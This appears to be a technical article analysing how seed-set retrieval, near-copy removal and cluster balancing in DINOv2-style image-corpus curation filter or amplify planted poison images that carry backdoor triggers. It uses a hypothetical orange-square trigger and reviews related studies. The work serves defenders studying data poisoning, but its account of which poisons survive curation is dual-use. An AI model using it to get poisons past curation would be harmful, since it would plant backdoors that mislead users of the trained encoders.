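# Seed-set retrieval and cluster-balanced sampling as filters or amplifiers of image poisons

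## Image poisons, curated web corpora, and how to measure filtering

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Other software uses the numbers to sort photographs into classes, find similar pictures or estimate how far away things are. Developers train the largest encoders on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, without labels, because labelling at that scale would cost too much. Software picks these images from a much larger crawl, usually by one of two rules, and nobody checks them one by one. Seed-set retrieval keeps web images that resemble those in a trusted dataset, called the seed set. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a common choice. Cluster balancing groups the crawled images by similarity and limits how many it takes from each group.

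Anyone can put an image on the web, including someone who wants to change how the trained encoder behaves. Developers adopted both rules to get better encoders, not to keep planted images out. But a step that discards 80 or 90 percent of its input will raise or lower the proportion of planted images in what remains, unless it discards them at exactly the same rate as other images.

### How an encoder learns without labels

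Many current encoders follow the recipe of DINOv2, which researchers at Meta published in 2023. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, train two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. The software cuts several crops from one photograph and gives different crops to the two networks. Each network turns its crop into scores over a long list of prototypes, which work like categories without names, and then into proportions that add up to one. Training adjusts the student so that its proportions p_s move towards the teacher's proportions p_t, by making this quantity small:

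L = −Σ p_t log p_s

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights, so it needs no training of its own. A second objective hides patches of the image from the student, which has to predict the teacher's output for them. Two more techniques stop the networks from giving every image the same output. The training signal comes only from the images. The networks have to give similar outputs for a crop of a dog's head and a crop of its back, and the easiest way to do that is to detect what the two crops have in common.

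After training, developers throw away the scoring part and keep the vector underneath it, the embedding. In the largest DINOv2 model it has 1,536 numbers. Similar images should have nearby embeddings, and the usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For two images s and r with embeddings f(s) and f(r) it is

m(s, r) = f(s) · f(r) / (‖f(s)‖ ‖f(r)‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With embeddings of just two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0.

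### Poisons, triggers and backdoors

A poison is an image that someone plants in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis distinguish targeted poisoning, which aims to make the model misclassify one particular image, from backdoor attacks, which aim to make it misclassify any image that carries a certain mark, called the trigger. Their trigger was a small checkerboard patch placed on the image. A backdoored model performs normally on images without the trigger, so testing it on ordinary images does not reveal the backdoor. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes compromised vision encoders in the same way.

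Suppose a wildlife charity uses a public encoder to build a program that sorts camera-trap photographs. The encoder's training data included many fox photographs that someone had posted with a small orange square in each. Training pulls together the encoder's outputs for crops of the same photograph, so crops showing the square end up with outputs close to those of crops showing a fox, even though no label connects the two. Later, a badger walks past a camera that has an orange square stuck to its lens cover. The encoder gives the picture an embedding close to those of foxes, and the program files it under "fox". Without the square, the program would correctly identify the badger. The fox photographs are the poisons, the orange square is the trigger, and the planted behaviour is the backdoor.

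The number of poisons an attack needs depends on how the model is trained. Carlini and Terzis attacked models that learn from images together with their captions. With 300 poisons among 3 million captioned images, or one in ten thousand, their backdoor worked about half the time when the model classified images directly from text descriptions. In the poisoned model, pairs of images with the trigger had a similarity of about 0.78, compared with a typical 0.1 for ordinary pairs. These figures do not carry over to encoders that learn from images alone, because captions let the attackers name the false class directly. Still, if hundreds of poisons among millions of images can be enough, a fivefold change in the poisons' share is worth knowing about.

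*DEFUSE* (2026) describes the corresponding threat for image-only training. The attacker adds images to the unlabelled dataset and knows that the developer uses self-supervised learning, the label-free training described above, but knows nothing else about the training. *DEFUSE* assumes the poisons are already in the training set, whereas an image posted on the web must first pass through a good deal of software to get there.

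### From crawl to corpus

The usual steps are crawling, safety filtering, removal of near-copies, selection and training. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues gathered image links from a public archive of web pages, dropped links to unsafe or restricted domains, and downloaded the rest. They also removed simple duplicates, filtered out sexual content and blurred identifiable faces. *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (Vo, Khalidov and colleagues, 2024) proposed the form of cluster balancing that DINOv3 later used. Vo, Khalidov and colleagues began with the same kind of crawl, and also discarded images whose shorter side was below 112 pixels or above 512. Both groups report 1.2 billion unique images at this stage.

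None of these filters is designed to detect poisons. A photograph of a fox with an orange square is a decent image from an ordinary website, and it contains nothing a safety filter is meant to remove. Carlini and Terzis point out more generally that developers do not intend automated cleaning as a security mechanism.

The selection step compares images using an older encoder, called the curation encoder, because the new one has not been trained yet. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet-22k, the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used DINOv2. Where a poison lands during selection therefore depends on the curation encoder's embedding of it, while its later effect depends on the encoder being trained.

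Recent pipelines follow this outline, with some additions. *IronViT* (2026) reports a count for each stage. Filtering and near-copy removal reduce about 85.5 million candidate images to 79 million. Pruning within clusters reduces that to 64 million, and hierarchical balanced sampling then selects the final 40 million. Stage-by-stage counts help in tracking poisons, because each stage has its own chance of dropping them and an overall count would not show which stage did.

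### Removing near-copies

Popular images appear on the web thousands of times, resized, cropped or overlaid with text. To thin out these copies, Oquab and colleagues used a copy detector that Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues built for content moderation and described in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). The detector is an encoder meant to give nearby embeddings to images that come from the same two-dimensional source image, such as two edited versions of one dog photograph, but not to photographs of two different dogs. Pizzi and colleagues trained it on images they had blurred, rotated, compressed or overlaid with text and emoji, and it learned to match copies despite such edits. The detector is still in use, and *MONET* (2026), which describes a large open dataset for text-to-image models, lists it among its steps.

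DINOv2 removes near-duplicates in two passes. The first starts with 1.3 billion images (a slightly higher figure, given in the paper's appendix). The software finds each image's 64 nearest neighbours and links those with a cosine similarity above 0.6. Images linked directly or through other images form one component, and the software keeps one image from each, which leaves 1.1 billion. The second pass compares these with the datasets later used to evaluate the encoder. It lowers the similarity threshold to 0.45 and discards every matching component entirely. This removes about 360 million images, compared with about 200 million in the first pass, and leaves 744 million.

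If someone uploads one picture 500 times with small changes, the first pass can reduce the 500 images to one before selection starts, provided the detector links all the versions. This follows from the rule, but neither paper tests it on planted images. Most of the fox photographs should get through, because they come from different source images and share only a small square, so they are not copies by the detector's definition. Pizzi and colleagues say more generally that a detector that summarises the whole image in one vector has trouble finding copied content when it fills only a little of the picture.

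They also list errors in the other direction. The detector may match different photographs of the same landmark, and images that consist entirely of text confuse it. A set of distinct poisons showing one famous building could therefore lose some images by accident. The second pass may also remove some poisons, especially any made by editing a photograph from an evaluation dataset. This is an inference from the detector's training on overlays, and how many poisons the pass would remove depends on which datasets the developer evaluates on.

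What remains after this step is the pool, the set of images from which selection draws.

### Corpora built by selection

The method has spread beyond the three Meta corpora to a more recent one. In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder named LingBot-Vision on about 161 million images. They followed the DINOv2 procedure, retrieving about 143 million of them from their own store of roughly 2 billion web images.

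| Corpus | Source | Images to select from | Images in the corpus | Main rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVD-142M | Oquab and colleagues | 744 million | 142 million | Seed-set retrieval | 5.2 |
| 100M-image corpus | Vo and colleagues | 743 million | 100 million | Cluster balancing | 7.4 |
| LVD-1689M | Siméoni and colleagues | about 17 billion | 1,689 million | Cluster balancing | 10 |
| LingBot-Vision corpus | Fu and colleagues | about 2 billion | 161 million | Seed-set retrieval | 12 |

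The first two pools come from nearly the same process, so they are a good pair for comparing the rules. The DINOv3 pool, by contrast, comes from public Instagram posts that had passed the platform's own moderation. In their section on data preparation, Siméoni and colleagues do not mention removing near-copies before clustering. If they removed none, a group of near-identical poisons would have entered selection at full size. Fu and colleagues also give a raw count for their 2 billion images and mention deduplication only for the retrieved images.

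Siméoni and colleagues use the name LVD-1689M both for the 1,689 million images that cluster balancing produced and for the complete training mix, which adds a retrieved part and several public datasets. In the table, LVD-1689M means the clustered part.

Curating the training data can make an encoder much more accurate. Siméoni and colleagues trained one encoder on each kind of data, with a shortened schedule, and compared them on iNaturalist 2021, a test of recognising plant and animal species. Accuracy was 70.1 percent with the raw pool, 81.3 with clustering, 86.0 with retrieval and 87.0 with the full mix. The differences were much smaller on plain ImageNet classification. The practice continues in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026), which reports a corpus of about 145 million images that combines public datasets with retrieved and class-balanced data.

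Some large encoders are trained without seed-set retrieval. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the Web-DINO models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, a web collection of captioned images. They found the models competitive with DINOv2 on standard vision tests. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) objects on principle to retrieval with benchmark images, because it biases the encoder towards the benchmarks, and argues for using 2 billion minimally curated images instead. Both corpora are still selected rather than plain samples of the web, since MetaCLIP has its own curation procedure and the second project samples images by how hard they are to reconstruct and filters out text-heavy ones. Dropping seed sets changes which images the selection favors, but how it affects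 poisons is still an open question.

### Survival rate and amplification factor

Two numbers describe what selection does to a set of poisons. Suppose the pool holds N images, P of them poisons, and the corpus holds M images, p of them poisons. The survival rate, p/P, is the fraction of the poisons that selection keeps. It can be computed for any other set of pool images too, so a curator can compare the survival rates of poisoned and clean fox photographs.

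The amplification factor A is the poisons' share of the corpus divided by their share of the pool:

A = (p/M) / (P/N) = (p/P) × (N/M)

Above 1, selection has amplified the poisons; below 1, it has filtered them. The right-hand form shows that the factor is just the survival rate times the ratio of pool to corpus, which is the last column of the table. If selection keeps no image twice, p cannot exceed P, the survival rate cannot exceed 1, and so

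A ≤ N/M

If curation keeps M of N images, it can multiply the poisons' share by at most N/M, which is about 5.2 for LVD-142M, 7.4 for the 100M-image corpus and 10 for the clustered part of DINOv3's data. The share stays the same if the fraction of poisons that survive is M/N, which is 19 percent, 13 percent and 10 percent respectively. Even a rule that discards 70 percent of the poisons would raise their share in all three pipelines, because 30 percent would survive.

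Take 1,000 poisons in the DINOv2 pool.

| Poisons that survive | Survival rate | Share of the corpus, per million | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| 300 | 30% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 191 | 19% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 5% | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The first column never exceeds 1,000 because selection without repetition only removes images. It can raise the poisons' share but not their number. Amplification here means that selection removed a larger fraction of the clean images than of the poisons. How worrying a factor of 5 is depends on whether the attack's success is determined by the poisons' share or their number.

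The condition about repetition may not hold for every corpus. Vo and colleagues state that when a cluster holds fewer images than its quota, their method takes all of them "without over-sampling", and Siméoni and colleagues use the same sampling algorithm. LVD-142M, however, may contain repeated images. Oquab and colleagues retrieved 32 web images for each of the 1,281,167 training images in ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class part of ImageNet, and they count 40,997,344 retrieved images, exactly 32 times as many. They also acknowledge that one web image can be among the nearest neighbours of several queries, so removing repeats should have brought the total below that multiple. If each poison appeared twice, the ceiling would double to 10.5.

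The factor by which curation changes the share of poisons also depends on the starting point, so a curator who reports a single factor should say which stage it starts from. LVD-142M contains about 17 million images that the developers copied from public datasets. These dilute any poisons from the web, and within the retrieved part alone the ceiling is 6.0. Near-copy removal also changes shares before selection begins. If a set of distinct poisons passes through it untouched while 1.3 billion images shrink to 744 million, their share grows by a factor of 1.7. Counted from the raw crawl, the ceiling for LVD-142M is then about 9. If the poisons are instead 500 versions of one picture and only one remains, the same step lowers their share, with a survival rate of 0.2 percent.

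### Three questions and little direct evidence

The ceiling only bounds the damage. How far the factor falls below it depends on the images, so someone who runs or inherits such a pipeline has three things to find out: whether seed-set retrieval drops poisons that lie far from every seed image, whether it favours poisons that resemble a seed category (as the fox photographs would if the seed set contains foxes), and whether a tight group of poisons gains share when the software balances clusters.

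Hardly anyone has directly measured how many poisoned images survive curation. The closest work on poisoned corpora of this type is *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), which describes the DINOv2 pipeline as a point of entry for attackers and proposes a detector that checks a corpus before training. The detector passes embeddings from an existing model, ImageBind, to a conventional classifier. The best version separated 500 normal images from 500 altered ones without error. But the altered images carry small changes, spread over the pixels, that make an image classifier fail, and the experiments test only whether the detector recognises such images. They do not put the images through retrieval, so they don't measure how many would survive the selection step.

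Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, did count poisons after selection, but in a much smaller setting. They poisoned 5 percent of CIFAR-10, a labelled set of small pictures in ten classes, and compared ways of choosing a subset for training. Rules that prefer images about which a model stays uncertain gave subsets with less than 5 percent poisons, an amplification factor below 1. However, single-epoch versions of these rules were unstable and often let many poisons through. Summing the uncertainty over many rounds of training brought the share of poisons close to zero. A rule that chooses images to cover the whole dataset evenly was more likely to let poisons in. Zhao and Wressnegger avoided balancing the subset across classes because that would make poisons from the attacker's target class more likely to enter.

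Those last two observations may also apply to cluster balancing, which likewise aims for even coverage, but the experimental conditions were very different from those of a web corpus. The uncertainty scores came from a classifier trained with labels, one image in twenty was a poison, and keeping 40 percent of the images could raise the poisons' share by at most a factor of 2.5. For pools of 700 million images or more, most conclusions about poisons have to come from arithmetic on the published selection rules and inference about where a given image's embedding is likely to fall.

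## Which web images seed-set retrieval keeps

For LVD-142M, the DINOv2 corpus, Oquab and colleagues list every seed set, the rule they applied to it and the number of images it brought in. Retrieval filled 124.9 million entries in the corpus from a pool of 744 million images. The same image may fill more than one entry, so retrieval kept at most 17 percent of the pool. Poisons that survive at a higher rate than that make up a larger share of the retrieved images than of the pool.

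For seed sets of more than a million images, Oquab and colleagues took the pool images nearest to each seed image (the neighbour rule). For smaller sets, they took images from the pool clusters that several seeds fell into (the cluster rule). Fu and colleagues later applied both rules, and Siméoni and colleagues used a similar retrieval method for one part of DINOv3's data.

### Large seed sets: the nearest images to each seed

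The curation encoder embeds every seed image and every pool image. For each seed image, the software then ranks the pool images by cosine similarity to that seed and keeps the top k.

| Seed set | Seed images | k | Places filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k | 14,197,086 | 4 | 56,788,344 |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,281,167 | 32 | 40,997,344 |
| Google Landmarks v2 | 1,580,470 | 4 | 6,321,880 |

Oquab and colleagues chose the larger k for ImageNet-1k to make its neighbours a core part of the corpus. The two ImageNet retrievals fill 97.8 million places, 78 percent of the retrieved total. Most poisons are therefore kept or dropped mainly according to how they rank among the neighbours of ImageNet photographs.

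Write r(s, x) for the rank of pool image x in the list of seed s, where 1 is the nearest. Under the neighbour rule, x survives if

r(s, x) ≤ k for at least one seed s

Seed-set retrieval selects images only by how they rank in similarity to each seed. Oquab and colleagues set similarity thresholds for removing near-copies but describe none for retrieval, so the software keeps k images for each seed, however poor the matches are. Suppose k is 2, and the pool images most similar to a photograph of a fox have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The software drops the one at 0.7 unless another seed retrieves it. If the best matches for a photograph of a rare musical instrument reach only 0.3 and 0.25, it keeps both. Whether a poison is kept therefore depends as much on the other images in the pool as on its own similarity to a seed.

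The search is also approximate. Oquab and colleagues used Faiss, a similarity-search library, with an index that compresses the embeddings and sorts them into groups, so that each query searches only some of the groups. Such an index can miss a true neighbour and return a slightly more distant image instead. A curator who recomputes the exact neighbours may get somewhat different images near the cut-off.

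### Competition for places

ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes averaging 1,281 training images each, so at 32 places per image, an average class has at most 41,000 places. ImageNet-22k has about 22,000 categories averaging some 650 images each, so at 4 places per image, an average category has about 2,600.

The share of a subject's pictures that can fill these places depends on how many the pool contains. The table below shows a hypothetical case in which a class's seeds retrieve only pictures of their own subject, no picture fills two places, and no other seeds retrieve pictures of that subject.

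| Pictures of the subject in the pool | Survival rate, ImageNet-1k class | Amplification factor within the retrieved part, ImageNet-1k class | Survival rate, category found only in ImageNet-22k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 6.0 | 26% |
| 41,000 | 100% | 6.0 | 6.3% |
| 100,000 | 41% | 2.4 | 2.6% |
| 244,000 | 17% | 1.0 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1% | 0.24 | 0.26% |

Under these assumptions, retrieval increases the share of pictures of an ImageNet-1k subject if the pool holds fewer than about 244,000 of them, and reduces it if the pool holds more. For a category found only in ImageNet-22k, the threshold is about 15,500. Retrieval can therefore reduce the share of a subject that is well represented among the seeds, because the web has so many pictures of it.

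The rates in the table are averages over all pictures of a subject, and poisons may be kept at a higher or lower rate. Suppose the pool holds a million fox photographs, 1,000 of them with the orange square, and one ImageNet-1k class of foxes provides 41,000 places. If the poisons rank like the other fox photographs, about 41 of them survive. If they all rank ahead of the clean photographs, all 1,000 survive. If the square pushes their embeddings slightly away from the seeds, perhaps none survive. The amplification factor can therefore be anywhere between 0 and 6 for the same class and number of poisons, depending on how the trigger affects the curation encoder's embeddings.

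The fixed number of places also limits how much someone can gain by posting more images, since the fox class has only 41,000 places however many poisons there are. If a million poisons joined a million clean fox photographs and ranked like them, about 20,500 poisons would survive, which is about 2 percent of the poisons but enough to fill half the places.

The order of retrieval and near-copy removal also matters. Oquab and colleagues removed near-copies before retrieval, which should stop many versions of one picture from filling a seed's whole list. Fu and colleagues removed them after retrieval. If their pool still contained near-copies during the search, 32 versions of one poison could fill all 32 places in a seed's list. Removing the copies later would leave one poison, but the clean images they displaced would still be missing. This is an inference from the order of the steps, and Fu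 and colleagues do not report whether it happened.

### Small seed sets: clusters that contain seeds

The cluster rule first splits the pool into 100,000 clusters with k-means, which puts each image in the group whose average embedding is closest. It then takes 10,000 images from every cluster that more than 3 seed images fall into. Oquab and colleagues capped the total at a million images per seed set to keep the datasets in balance.

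Retrieval takes 10,000 images from each cluster that contains at least four seeds and none from the rest. Oquab and colleagues describe sampling images within these clusters, so an image's own distance from the seeds seems to make no difference. A poison can survive without closely resembling any seed, as long as k-means puts it in the same cluster as four of them. With 744 million images in 100,000 clusters, the average cluster holds 7,440 images, so it can include a fairly wide range of pictures.

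The cap treats the seed sets very unequally. Dividing the number of candidates by 10,000 gives the number of clusters that qualified.

| Seed set | Seed images | Clusters that qualified | Candidates | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmsterTime, old photographs | 1,231 | 83 | 0.83 million | 0.83 million | 100% |
| Flowers-102 | 1,020 | 106 | 1.06 million | 1.0 million | 94% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | 275 | 2.75 million | 1.0 million | 36% |
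| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 722 | 7.22 million | 1.0 million | 14% |
| Food-101 | 75,750 | 2,167 | 21.67 million | 1.0 million | 4.6% |
| Met (museum artworks) | 397,121 | 6,286 | 62.86 million | 1.0 million | 1.6% |

A candidate from a flower cluster is 59 times as likely to survive the cap as one from an artwork cluster. The difference comes from how many clusters share each set's million places, not from the images themselves. The flower seeds fall into few clusters, while the artworks are spread over thousands.

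The row for the segmentation part of Pascal VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs, lists 1,464 seed images and 10.14 million candidates. These figures are inconsistent, because that many candidates would mean 1,014 clusters with at least four seeds each, or at least 4,056 seeds. The row's label refers to an enlarged version of the training set, so the image count probably belongs to the smaller standard version.

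If the cap drops candidates at random, the survival rate for one seed set follows directly. Let c be the number of images in a qualifying cluster and q the number of clusters that qualified. Then an image in that cluster survives with probability

min(1, 10,000/c) × min(1, 100/q)

In a cluster of 20,000 images, this gives 47 percent for Flowers-102, 2.3 percent for Food-101 and 0.8 percent for the Met collection. Poisons among flower pictures would become a larger share of the data by this route alone, while poisons among artworks would have to be kept mainly through other seed sets.

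Several sets may well draw on the same cluster. Four of the small seed sets (NYU Depth V2, SUN RGB-D, ADE20K and SUN397) contain many indoor scenes. If a cluster of 20,000 bedroom photographs qualifies for all four, the survival rates for its images are 4.6, 10.3, 2.4 and 2.6 percent respectively. If the draws are independent, each image has a 19 percent chance of surviving at least one, slightly above the pool-wide rate. Developers choose seed sets to cover the tasks they care about, and when several tasks share a subject, images of that subject are more likely to be kept.

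### Images that fill more than one place

An image that is among the nearest neighbours of two seeds can enter the corpus twice, which Oquab and colleagues call a collision. They found by inspection that retrieving many more than 4 neighbours per seed still gave good matches, but larger numbers caused more collisions, so they settled on 4, except for ImageNet-1k, where they used 32.

The published counts make no deduction for images retrieved more than once. All three totals under the neighbour rule are exact multiples of k, and the figure for the whole corpus, 142,109,386, is the exact sum of all the rows. These cannot be counts of different images. The neighbour rule fills 104.1 million places from 744 million images, so even if each seed picked its neighbours at random, about 7 million places would go to images that already had one. Real seeds would produce more repeats, because many of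 them show the same subject and lie close together. Most ImageNet-1k photographs are presumably also in ImageNet-22k and so serve as seeds in both retrievals. Their 4 nearest neighbours from one retrieval would be among the 32 from the other, which alone would make about 5 million places repeats.

The counts under the cluster rule are similarly odd. They are all exact multiples of 10,000, as if every qualifying cluster had at least 10,000 images, although the average cluster is smaller than that. Perhaps the software drew some images repeatedly, or formed the clusters before removing near-copies, when they would have been larger. Or perhaps the reported figures are the number of clusters multiplied by 10,000 rather than actual counts of images.

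The counts are therefore best read as numbers of places. It is unknown whether the software later removed repeated images, but the ceiling of 5.2 on the amplification factor is too low either way. If it removed them, the corpus has fewer than 142 million images and the ceiling is higher. For example, it would be 6.6 if 30 million repeats were removed. If the software kept them, the ceiling doesn't hold, because one poison in the lists of 20 seeds would fill 20 places.

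Fu and colleagues leave less doubt about their corpus. They remove duplicates and then draw every image with equal probability during training, so no image should count twice and the ceiling of 12 should hold.

### Hubs

Researchers have studied how many lists a single item can enter, using data other than images. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) examined a point's k-occurrences, the number of times it appears among the k nearest neighbours of other points in a dataset. The average is always k, since each point contributes k entries to the lists. But in data with many dimensions, a few points, called hubs, appear in many lists, while others, called antihubs, appear in none. *scikit-hubness* (2019) presents software for measuring and reducing this effect, and gives odd music recommendations as one consequence of it. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval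 Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes hubs that turn up in the search results of many unrelated queries.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain the effect with points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around a centre. In many dimensions, two such points x and y almost always lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between them is then close to

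‖x‖² + ‖y‖²

If three points have squared distances of 95, 100 and 105 from the centre, their squared distances from a fourth point, itself at a squared distance of 100 from the centre, are about 195, 200 and 205. Replacing the fourth point with any other changes all three numbers by the same amount, so the point at 95 remains the nearest. It becomes a neighbour of almost everything because it is slightly closer to the centre.

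Salvy and colleagues confirm that hubs disappear under cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, if the points are spread evenly over a sphere. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, so points in denser regions still appear in more nearest-neighbor lists. A larger sample does not help, because the shape of the distribution causes the hubs. Salvy and colleagues also found hubs in embedding spaces that researchers commonly use to evaluate generative models.

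That finding concerns neighbours within one dataset, whereas in retrieval each seed has a list of pool images. Oquab and colleagues do not report how evenly the list entries are distributed among pool images in LVD-142M, but the distribution is probably uneven there too. A poison that was a hub would fill many places if the developer kept repeats. If the developer removed them, it would fill only one, and the corpus would lose the other images that might have had those places. A poison that was an antihub would drop out even if it looked much like a seed. This can happen because thousands of other pool images may be nearer to the poison's nearest seed than the poison is.

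### How much selection depends on single seeds

*Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026), a privacy study, provides the most direct measurements of how individual seeds affect a selection. It tested whether someone who sees a curated public dataset can tell which private images guided the selection. The private images served as the seed set and came from six datasets of everyday, medical and satellite images. The pool was CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 million captioned web images. Each pool image's score was its similarity to the nearest seed, and the software kept the images with the highest scores.

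Many seeds had no influence. In PatchCamelyon, a set of medical images, 98.28 percent of the seeds were not the nearest seed to any pool image, so leaving one of them out would have changed no score. The same was true of 34.16 percent of the seeds in STL-10, a set of images of everyday objects. Wahdany and colleagues wrote a program that starts from a guess at the seed set, reruns the selection, compares the result with the real one and corrects the guess. The program recovered every seed that had any influence, using only the list of selected images.

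Another method scores a pool image by its average estimated effect on all the seeds. Attacks on those scores did little better than chance when the seed set was large. The strong dependence on individual seeds therefore comes from using the nearest seed, because one close seed is enough to give an image a high score, whatever the other seeds look like. Adding random noise to the similarities weakened the dependence. In one test, noise cut the share of seeds that an attacker could identify at a false alarm rate of 1 percent from 98.4 to 5.4 percent, and more noise cut it to 1.1 percent.

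One of the experiments comes close to testing whether poisons survive. Wahdany and colleagues planted images in the pool that each lay close to one seed and far from the others, and took the selection of such an image as a sign that its seed was in use. With 100 seeds from a satellite dataset, they identified 21.4 percent of the seeds in use while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. In a separate check, five planted images with unrelated captions left a measurable trace in models trained on up to a million images. The experiments show that a single seed can determine whether a planted image is selected. They do not measure how often planted images survive in general, and the trace in the trained models depended on the captions, which DINOv2's training does not use.

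DINOv2's neighbour rule works in the opposite direction from the one Wahdany and colleagues used. They looked for the nearest seed to each pool image, so a seed far from the whole pool had no effect. Oquab and colleagues looked for the nearest pool images to each seed, so even the most isolated seed retrieves 4 or 32 images. Under this rule, the many unused seeds in a set like PatchCamelyon would have retrieved images too. LVD-142M should therefore depend on a larger proportion of its seeds than the corpora in the privacy study did, and an odd picture in ImageNet can bring in other odd pictures.

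### Poisons far from the seeds and poisons near them

Retrieval should discard most poisons that lie far from every seed. The neighbour rule drops one if at least k pool images are closer to each seed, and the cluster rule drops it if its cluster holds no more than three seeds from any one small set. In a pool of 744 million images, both conditions should usually hold. The exceptions are poisons that rank among the k nearest images to an isolated seed because it has few good matches, and poisons that k-means groups with seeds they do not closely resemble. This is an inference from the rules, not a measurement.

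Retrieval is more likely to keep poisoned images near a seed category than distant ones, but their share rises only if there are enough retrieval slots for images of their subject. If the subject is uncommon and has many seeds, the poisons' share of the retrieved images can rise sixfold, or more if duplicates are kept. If the web has millions of images of the subject, that share can fall well below their share of the original pool, unless the poisons rank ahead of the clean images.

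ImageNet-22k's categories cover so much that few web images may be far from all of them. If so, retrieval would filter out few poisons by subject alone. But it still discards at least 83 percent of the pool, however well the seeds cover it. The ImageNet-22k retrieval keeps only four images per seed, so a poison on a covered subject still has to outrank other pictures of that subject.

Seed-set retrieval would probably drop nearly all charts and documents, because it has too few places for them. Fan and colleagues used a small vision-language model to classify the 2 billion web images in their training set. It found readable text in about half of them, and charts, tables or documents in 1.3 percent. If the DINOv2 pool had the same proportions, it would contain about 9.7 million charts and documents. These may be close to the seeds, because ImageNet-1k has classes for web sites, menus and book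 jackets. But even if five whole ImageNet-1k classes retrieved only charts and documents, they would have room for 205,000, or about 2 percent of them.

The trained encoders give only weak evidence about whether DINOv2's retrieval dropped chart images. Fan and colleagues connected encoders to a language model and tested them with questions about images. On a test about charts, DINOv2 scored 18.0 percent, and an encoder of the same size trained on their web images scored 19.2. Training only on the 1.3 percent of those images with charts and documents raised the score to 36.9. An encoder can evidently learn more about charts when its data are full of them, but the gap between 18.0 and 19.2 is too small to indicate how many chart images the retrieval dropped.

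## Which groups of images gain share under cluster balancing

Cluster balancing needs no seed set and takes images from every group in the pool, so even a poison that resembles nothing in ImageNet can be selected. Vo and colleagues designed the method to even out web data, in which a few subjects such as websites and dogs dominate. To test the effect of this imbalance, they resampled ImageNet so that a few classes became much larger than the rest. An encoder trained on the original version identified 82.7 percent of test images correctly, compared with 57.0 percent for one trained on the most uneven version.

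Cluster balancing is meant to raise the share of rare subjects, but a small batch of poisons can look just like a rare subject in embedding space.

### Why plain k-means does not balance a pool

K-means divides points into a chosen number of clusters, k. The software starts with k centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points, the centroid, and repeats both steps until the clusters settle. This reduces the distortion, which is the total squared distance between the points and the centroids of their clusters:

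distortion = Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

Taking the same number of images from each cluster balances a pool only if every subject occupies about the same number of clusters. When Vo and colleagues ran k-means on web images, 300 of the 10,000 clusters showed websites, so equal sampling would have given websites 300 times the quota of a subject with one cluster.

The paper illustrates the problem with 5,004 points on a line: 5,000 spaced evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, two at 2 and two at 3. Asked for three clusters, a person would put the centroids at 1, 2 and 3. The distortion is then 16.7, all of it from the dense group around 1. Splitting that group between centroids at 0.95 and 1.05 cuts its distortion to 4.2. The third centroid then sits at 2.5 and covers the other four points, which adds 4 × 0.5² = 1. The total is about 5.2 (the paper gives 6.0), so k-means splits the dense group and merges the two rare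 ones. Taking two points from each cluster now yields four from the dense group and two from the rare groups, whereas the person's clusters would have yielded two from the dense group and four from the rare ones.

For very large datasets there is a general formula, which Vo and colleagues take from earlier work by Paul Zador. If p is the density of the data and d the number of dimensions, the density of the centroids is proportional to

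p^(d/(d+2))

In one dimension, the density of k-means centroids grows as the density of images to the power 1/3, so a region 1,000 times as dense as another gets only 10 times as many centroids. In 1,000 dimensions the exponent is 0.998, and the dense region gets 986 times as many. Clusters then hold nearly equal numbers of images, and taking the same number from each is almost the same as drawing at random. A small group of poisons would roughly keep its original share under plain k-means.

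Raising the distances to a higher power than 2 would help, because outlying points would count for more and the number of points in a region would count for less. But finding the centroids then takes a lot of computation for a large pool, so Vo and colleagues apply ordinary k-means repeatedly instead.

### Clustering the clusters

Their method, hierarchical k-means with resampling, builds a tree from the bottom up. For the pool of 743 million images, it works like this:

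1. K-means sorts the image embeddings into 10 million leaf clusters of about 74 images each.
2. K-means then sorts the 10 million centroids into 500,000 clusters. Each centroid counts as one point, whether its cluster holds 5 images or 500.
3. From each new cluster, the software takes the few centroids closest to the middle, runs k-means on this thinner set, and assigns all 10 million centroids to the new centres. It does this ten times. Every cluster contributes about the same number of points, so crowded regions lose the most.
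4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 to group the 500,000 clusters into 50,000, and those into 10,000 top-level clusters.

In theory, each round of k-means raises the density to the power d/(d+2). Vo and colleagues prove that this always brings the density closer to uniform, unless it is already uniform. The speed of this change depends on d. The table shows how many times as many centroids a region gets if its data are 1,000 times as dense as elsewhere. The last column treats each of the 31 k-means runs that Vo and colleagues count in their four-level version as a full round, which somewhat overstates the evening-out.

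| Dimensions | After 1 round | After 31 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 534 | 1.4 |
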